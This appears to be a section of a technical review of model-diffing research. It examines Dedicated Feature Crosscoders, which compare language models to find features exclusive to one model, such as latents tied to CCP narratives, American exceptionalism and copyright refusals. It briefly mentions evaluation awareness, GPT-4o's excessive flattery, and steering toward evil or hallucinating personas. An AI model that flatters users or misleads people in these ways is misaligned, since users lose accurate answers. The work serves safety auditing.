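All these methods work at one chosen layer per model, so they can show that two models represent similar information but not how each model computes it. Suppose two models are given "17 + 25 =" and both represent the answer, 42, at the chosen layer. One might add the digits and carry the 1, while the other might have memorized many sums. A shared latent for "42" would reconstruct both representations perfectly, even though the models could behave differently on a sum that neither has seen before.

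Different models may also use the same information differently. Ognev and colleagues added each latent's decoder vector to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. For a typical latent, two models shared only 19 percent of these tokens, compared with almost none for mismatched latents. The true agreement is probably higher, since a latent for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and equivalent Chinese words in Qwen. In a separate test with 12 latents, steering moved all four models toward the labeled concept, but latents that merely detect a particular word, such as the name of a month, had no such effect in any model. The researchers claim only partial agreement in function.

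Stitching gives somewhat more direct evidence about use, because the second model's later layers take their input from the first model. But the map can rearrange the information into whatever form those layers need, and stitching doesn't examine the early layers that produced it. To show that two models compute a feature in the same way, researchers would need to trace which earlier latents activate it in each model, then change those latents and check that the feature responds similarly in both.

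## Dedicated latents and the search for differences across architectures

Universal SAEs and SharedSAE reward latents that work for every model, so they are poor at finding features that only one model has. Standard crosscoders have a milder form of the same bias. In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which reserves part of the dictionary for each model. They used it to compare models from different companies, aiming to find behaviors that nobody had thought to test for.

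### A dictionary in three parts

Before training, a DFC divides its latents into three sets: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. A latent in $I_A$ reads only A's activations and contributes only to A's reconstruction. Leaving out constants, the loss is

$$ \Big\lVert x^A - \sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^B \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} . $$

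BatchTopK keeps the activations sparse. The last term, with $\alpha = 0.03$, trains inactive latents to predict the remaining error, which brings some of them back into use.

The gradients show why a standard crosscoder tends to make latents shared. Let $r^A$ and $r^B$ be the parts of the two activation vectors that the crosscoder has not yet explained. For an active latent in a standard crosscoder,

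$$ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i^B} = -2 f_i\, r^B, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = -2\,\big(r^A\cdot d_i^A + r^B\cdot d_i^B\big). $$

Because training moves each quantity against its gradient, the latent's decoder vector for B starts to grow as soon as the latent is regularly active alongside something unexplained in B. Once that vector is nonzero, B's error also affects $f_i$, so training adjusts when the latent is active to suit both models. In this way, a latent that began as a feature of A alone can become shared. In a DFC, $d_i^B$ stays at zero for every latent in $I_A$, so neither change can happen. The satire latent in the earlier example looked shared because it had acquired a vector for politics in the other model, which would be impossible for a latent in $I_A$.

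However, the loss doesn't require the features in $I_A$ to be absent from B. If both models represent hiking trails, one shared latent can reconstruct the feature in both, but so can one latent in $I_A$ and another in $I_B$. BatchTopK gives some advantage to the shared latent, which takes one place per token instead of two. But the latent in $I_A$ gets no training signal from B's error, so it learns whatever most reduces the error that the other latents leave in A, whether or not B has the same feature. The researchers fixed its relative decoder norm at exactly 1, so its place in the partition isn't evidence that the feature is exclusive to A.

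The researchers also choose the size of each partition. If they reserve 6,500 latents for a model with only 500 features of its own, the other 6,000 must stay inactive, split those features further, or represent something both models have.

### Recovering known differences in a toy model

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on the toy model described earlier, in which each model has about 51 of the 2,048 concepts (2.5 percent) that the other lacks. A latent counted as recovering a concept if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction, which is very unlikely by chance in 256 dimensions.

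Averaged over five random seeds, the DFC outperformed standard crosscoders and designated shared latents by the widest margin when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case in real models. The DFC still learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter than with the other designs.

The DFC usually produced more false positives too. Some were shared concepts that it had placed in an exclusive partition, and others were latents that matched no concept. The researchers expect the unmatched latents to be easy to filter out in real models because their descriptions should fail the detection test, but the misplaced shared concepts would pass it.

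The toy data is also easier for every design than real activations, because each shared concept is active on the same inputs and with the same strength in both models, and an exact affine map connects the two versions. The test therefore leaves out concepts that two models share but use in different contexts, which often look exclusive to one model in real crosscoders.

### Two comparisons across architectures

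The researchers then compared two pairs of real models. One was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The other was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further for reasoning. Each crosscoder had 131,072 latents, with an average of 200 active per token. The main runs reserved 5 percent of the latents, or about 6,550, for each model and left 90 percent shared.

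The training text was half web pages and half chatbot conversations. After token alignment, it yielded 100 million pairs of middle-layer activations. Activations with more than twice the typical norm in their batch were excluded from the loss. This mattered most for Qwen, where some activations, especially on the first token, had ten times the typical norm.

For Llama and Qwen, the DFC and a standard crosscoder each explained 0.817 of the variance, and their average detection scores were 87.78 and 87.77 percent. Partitioning the latents therefore did not worsen reconstruction, but these results don't show that the latents ended up in the right parts of the partition.

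The exclusive partitions seem to have had more latents than they needed. In the whole DFC, 5.0 percent of latents were inactive, compared with 9.5 percent in Qwen's partition and 21 percent in Llama's. If these percentages use the same definition of inactive, an exclusive latent was about four times as likely to be inactive as a shared one.

Before looking for differences, the researchers checked that the shared latents connected the two models. They translated steering vectors for an "evil" and a "hallucinating" persona from Llama to Qwen, in addition to the sycophantic vector described earlier. With the hallucinating vector, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. With the evil vector, Llama's reply was bleak and nihilistic, and Qwen's was manipulative. This is evidence that the shared latents are aligned, but it doesn't test the exclusive latents, which weren't used in the translation.

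### The exclusivity score

Since a latent's place in the partition proves nothing, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a separate test of exclusivity. Their exclusivity score measures whether a latent's effect on one model can be reproduced in the other:

1. Train an affine map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder.
2. Use the map to translate the latent's decoder vector into the other model's space.
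3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effects have nothing in common. The researchers scored only latents that were active, had a detection score of at least 0.8 and had a recognizable steering effect in their own model. They also checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand.

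They then compared a random sample from the DFC's exclusive partitions with the 500 latents per model that had the most extreme relative decoder norms in the standard crosscoder. The DFC's scores were concentrated near 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's were near 1. Scores for shared latents were almost the same in both designs. The latents chosen from the standard crosscoder were far from exclusive, since their average relative decoder norms imply that the shorter decoder vector was roughly 13 percent as long as the longer one for Llama's latents and 20 percent for Qwen's.

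The comparison is evidence that the partition changes which latents a researcher finds. But a score of 5 for a single latent is weak evidence that the other model lacks the feature, because any failure of the translation gives the same result. One latent with a top score made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user." Qwen presumably represents the concept of a floating island too, so the map more likely failed to find the right direction. The results of Ognev and colleagues showed that such maps are far from exact.

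The translation formula in the paper may add to the problem. It applies the whole affine map, including the constant $b$, to the decoder vector. But a decoder vector $d$ is a change in the activations, and the constant cancels out of a change:

$$ \big[(x + d)W + b\big] - \big[xW + b\big] = dW . $$

If the code follows the printed formula, it adds the same offset to every translated vector. In three of the paper's five sample cases, the translation made Qwen repeat sentences about "the user," although the latents represented floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal time limits. The shared offset could cause this, or Qwen might break down this way under any strong steering. Either problem would produce high exclusivity scores for latents that aren't exclusive.

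A random sample of latents with perfect scores supports the same conclusion. It included Llama latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather and tourist transport, and Qwen latents for leap years, the Django web framework and dowries. Both models very likely represent all of these subjects. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier on the other model's activations to predict when a latent is active. Such a classifier would probably succeed for the hiking latent.

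### Latents that change one model's behavior

The clearest finding for Qwen was a latent related to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to explain the significance of June 4, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. When the researchers steered against the latent, Qwen described the protests, the use of troops and reports of civilian deaths. When they steered toward it, Qwen defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability.

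The text that activates the latent most strongly includes official narratives and the language of state media, but also politically sensitive topics more generally. Its automated description mentions human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists and religious groups in China, but not the official narratives or state media language. The latent may therefore represent a sensitive subject that later layers have learned to answer with refusals or official positions. A reader would not guess from the description alone which way the latent steers the model.

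Qwen's partition also contained narrower latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. Steering with them turned Qwen's replies to "What's on your mind?" to these subjects. With the Taiwan latent at three times its maximum activation, Qwen's output included the claim that it was "the only legitimate government of China."

In Llama, the researchers found a latent for American exceptionalism. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally named Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. When the researchers added the latent at half its maximum activation, Llama put the United States first in many fields. Steering in the opposite direction had no clear effect.

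The researchers steered with the main CCP latent and the American exceptionalism latent on 30 prompts each and had Claude rate the answers. Each latent strongly changed its own model's answers but had almost no effect on the other model's. On questions about other countries, the answers still shifted toward the Communist Party or the United States, so the latents don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

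The comparison of GPT-OSS with the DeepSeek model gave three more latents of this kind. One made GPT-OSS introduce itself as ChatGPT. Another controlled its refusals on copyright grounds. Steering toward this latent made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and steering against it made the model attempt the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody." The model mostly invented the lyrics, so the latent controls the refusal and not the model's memory of the text. The third was another CCP latent, in the DeepSeek model. The paper treats it as a replication in a separate model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so the feature may have come from Qwen3-8B.

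The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected, because Jiralerspong and Bricken say they didn't know about this difference in advance. They had expected the political latents because of earlier work on subjects that models refuse to discuss. But their 2026 Anthropic post, *A “diff” tool for AI*, describes the CCP latent as the kind of "unknown unknown" the method is meant to catch.

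### Most exclusive latents mark no difference in behavior

Jiralerspong and Bricken state plainly that most latents in the exclusive partitions don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. These are the numbers at each stage of their search in the Llama and Qwen comparison:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the partition | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
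| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 |
| Presented with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

The five latents in the last row are less than 1 percent of the 602 that Claude flagged. That share doesn't measure precision, because the researchers selected their clearest examples and didn't study every flagged latent in depth. "Interpretable" is also a lenient standard here, because the detection test used random text for its inactive examples.

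Claude flagged latents whose descriptions suggested harmful content, so the flagged latents mostly represent harmful subjects. Sexual content accounted for 40 percent of the flagged Llama latents, and violence for 24 percent of the Qwen ones. Many subjects appeared in both partitions, including hacking instructions, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Each model had dedicated latents for these subjects even though the two models refuse such requests in similar ways.

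The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same safety behavior through different internal mechanisms. A simpler explanation is that the DFC split one shared feature into two exclusive latents, which its loss allows. Since the training data already pairs the models' tokens, one could check whether the two hacking latents are active on the same text. If they are, they probably represent the same feature, and listing such pairs would be an easy way to remove false positives.

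The political latents had no such duplicates. The researchers found no latent for CCP narratives in Llama's partition and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen's.

### How stable are the findings?

To see how much depends on chance, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the 5 percent DFC with three random seeds. They also trained one DFC with 1 percent partitions and one with 3 percent partitions. The paper sometimes reports the three seeds and sometimes all five runs:

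| Latent | Three seeds, 5% partitions | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| CCP narratives | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| South China Sea | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Only the first column measures the effect of the seed alone. Anthropic reports that the method rediscovered the CCP latent in five of five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four of five, but those runs also differed in partition size. The results show that a small partition can be enough to find the broadest differences. The narrower latents for Hong Kong and Taiwan appeared only with 5 percent partitions.

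Three seeds are too few for a precise estimate. If a latent appears in two runs out of three, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate is about 9 to 99 percent. The paper also matches latents between runs by what they seem to represent, and the descriptions vary. The CCP latent's description in the first seed mentions dissent and persecution in China, while that of the closest latent in the second seed mentions authoritarian governments in general, particularly communist ones. Because the models are the same in every run, one could check whether these are the same latent by comparing the decoder vectors directly, as Paulo and Belrose did for SAEs.

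In its single training run, the standard crosscoder also learned a broad latent for authoritarian governments, with an emphasis on China. But this latent ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who checked only the first thousand latents would have missed it. The only comparable latent for Llama was about American political discourse in general and ranked 6,063rd.

### A missing representation or a missing concept

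The CCP latent appears only in Qwen's partition. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for this concept, that Llama has no direct linear counterpart, and that the models behave differently as a result. Llama could still describe the party's positions, such as its view of Taiwan, if asked, perhaps by combining several more general features.

Even this narrower claim depends on the affine map. When the translated CCP vector fails to steer Llama, Llama may lack the direction, or the map may have translated it incorrectly. Researchers could test this by deriving a vector from Llama's own activations without a dictionary, as they did for persona vectors, using prompts that make Llama argue for the party's positions. If that vector steered Llama as the latent steers Qwen, Llama would have a representation too, and the difference would be that Qwen uses its representation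 by default.

This difference may be the one that matters to an auditor. A developer who wants to know whether a new model will censor its answers needs to know what the model does unprompted, and the steering results help show this even if the exclusivity label is wrong.

### Screening, then verification

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the DFC only as a first screen. An auditor would read the descriptions of the exclusive latents, pick out suspicious ones, and test them with steering and separate evaluations of the model's behavior. The two argue that a safety audit should favor recall (the share of real differences it finds) over precision (the share of its findings that are real). An auditor can examine and dismiss a false finding, but a missed difference may reach the public.

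This is reasonable as long as the auditor has time to dismiss the false ones. Automated interpretation took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each experiment. If a person then spent 15 minutes on each of the 602 flagged latents, the check would take about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, for one pair of models. An auditor with one week would have to skip about three quarters of the latents and would again miss some of the real differences.

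The flagging step can also miss changes in behavior because it selects descriptions that sound harmful, so a change with an innocuous description may never reach the steering stage. Jiralerspong and Bricken give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and suggest that model diffing might have caught it. But a latent for warm, agreeable replies might not look suspicious. Ranking latents by how differently the two models behave when each latent is active would fit the audit's purpose better.

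Steering doesn't remove every kind of false positive either. It can show that a latent has no effect, but it can't show that a latent is exclusive to one model, because a feature that both models share can have a strong effect in each.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

In its post, Anthropic describes monitoring model updates as a particularly useful application, again with GPT-4o as the example. However, an updated model and its predecessor are usually closely related, and in preliminary comparisons of such models the DFC still produced mirrored latents. The partition doesn't prevent this because it has a place for each latent in a mirrored pair.

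*Delta-Crosscoder*, which Jiralerspong co-wrote, goes further and says that DFCs do not in practice solve the problem of finding the small changes made by narrow fine-tuning. This claim fits the preliminary results, but the paper's main comparison doesn't test it, because it covers only designated shared latents and standard BatchTopK crosscoders. DFCs may be better suited to comparing unrelated models, which differ more.

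### Tests by other groups

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, researchers at Northwestern University tested the design on two related models, Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained by RL to call external tools. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders on the pair. If the DFC worked as intended, the partition for the RL model would contain everything that makes that model better at calling tools.

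The results "partially refute" this, in the paper's words. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, the model chose a correct tool on 6.8 percent of prompts on average, up from zero. Latents reserved for the RL model can't contribute to the base model's reconstruction, so the improvement in the DFCs must have come through other latents, most likely shared ones. The gain was 6.1 percentage points with DFCs and 8.9 with standard crosscoders, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

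In a second test, they added a penalty on the exclusive latents. This reduced the RL model's average gain from reconstruction from 35.2 to 32.0 points with 10 percent partitions, and from 34.8 to 25.8 with 5 percent partitions. The researchers infer that the penalty pushed information about tools into the shared latents, where it was less useful. They conclude that the partition concentrates the most specific features rather than collecting the whole difference between the models. The evidence is noisy. With 10 percent partitions, the drop depends on one of six matched pairs of runs, in which the gain fell from 64 to 25 points. Without that pair, the average gain would be higher with the penalty than without it.

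The partition did make steering simpler. Adding a single exclusive latent to the RL model raised its rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. The standard crosscoder's best single latent raised it by 47.5 points, and reaching that crosscoder's maximum gain of 70 points took 33 latents. Across all settings, the two designs didn't differ significantly. The researchers also chose the best of many settings using the same 40 prompts on which they measured the effect, and they have not repeated the result on new prompts.

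*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applied the same partition to two vision models, DINO and CLIP, using dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions. On toy data, the partition made collisions between different features much rarer. For the real models, the study also trained a separate dictionary on each model and checked which of its blocks appeared in the joint dictionary. The joint dictionary recovered 82 percent of DINO's blocks, and 73 percent of those were in the part reserved for DINO. It recovered only 53 percent of CLIP's blocks, mostly in the shared part.

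The study does not establish whether CLIP's features are largely a subset of DINO's or are just harder to recover. The DINO result is also ambiguous, because a reserved partition learns only from one model's error, much as an ordinary SAE does. It would therefore tend to match a dictionary trained on that model even if the other model had the same features.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also worked across architectures, comparing an ordinary "dense" model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It used designated shared latents instead of a full partition. The crosscoder assigned many more exclusive latents to the dense model, and the relative decoder norms didn't form three clear clusters.

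None of these studies repeats the comparison of Llama with Qwen, so the evidence for the political latents still comes from one team's runs. Developers have begun to use model diffing in audits. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's published safety report on that model, which describes using model diffing to track how the model's awareness of being evaluated developed during training. In March 2026, Anthropic said it had not applied the DFC to frontier models.
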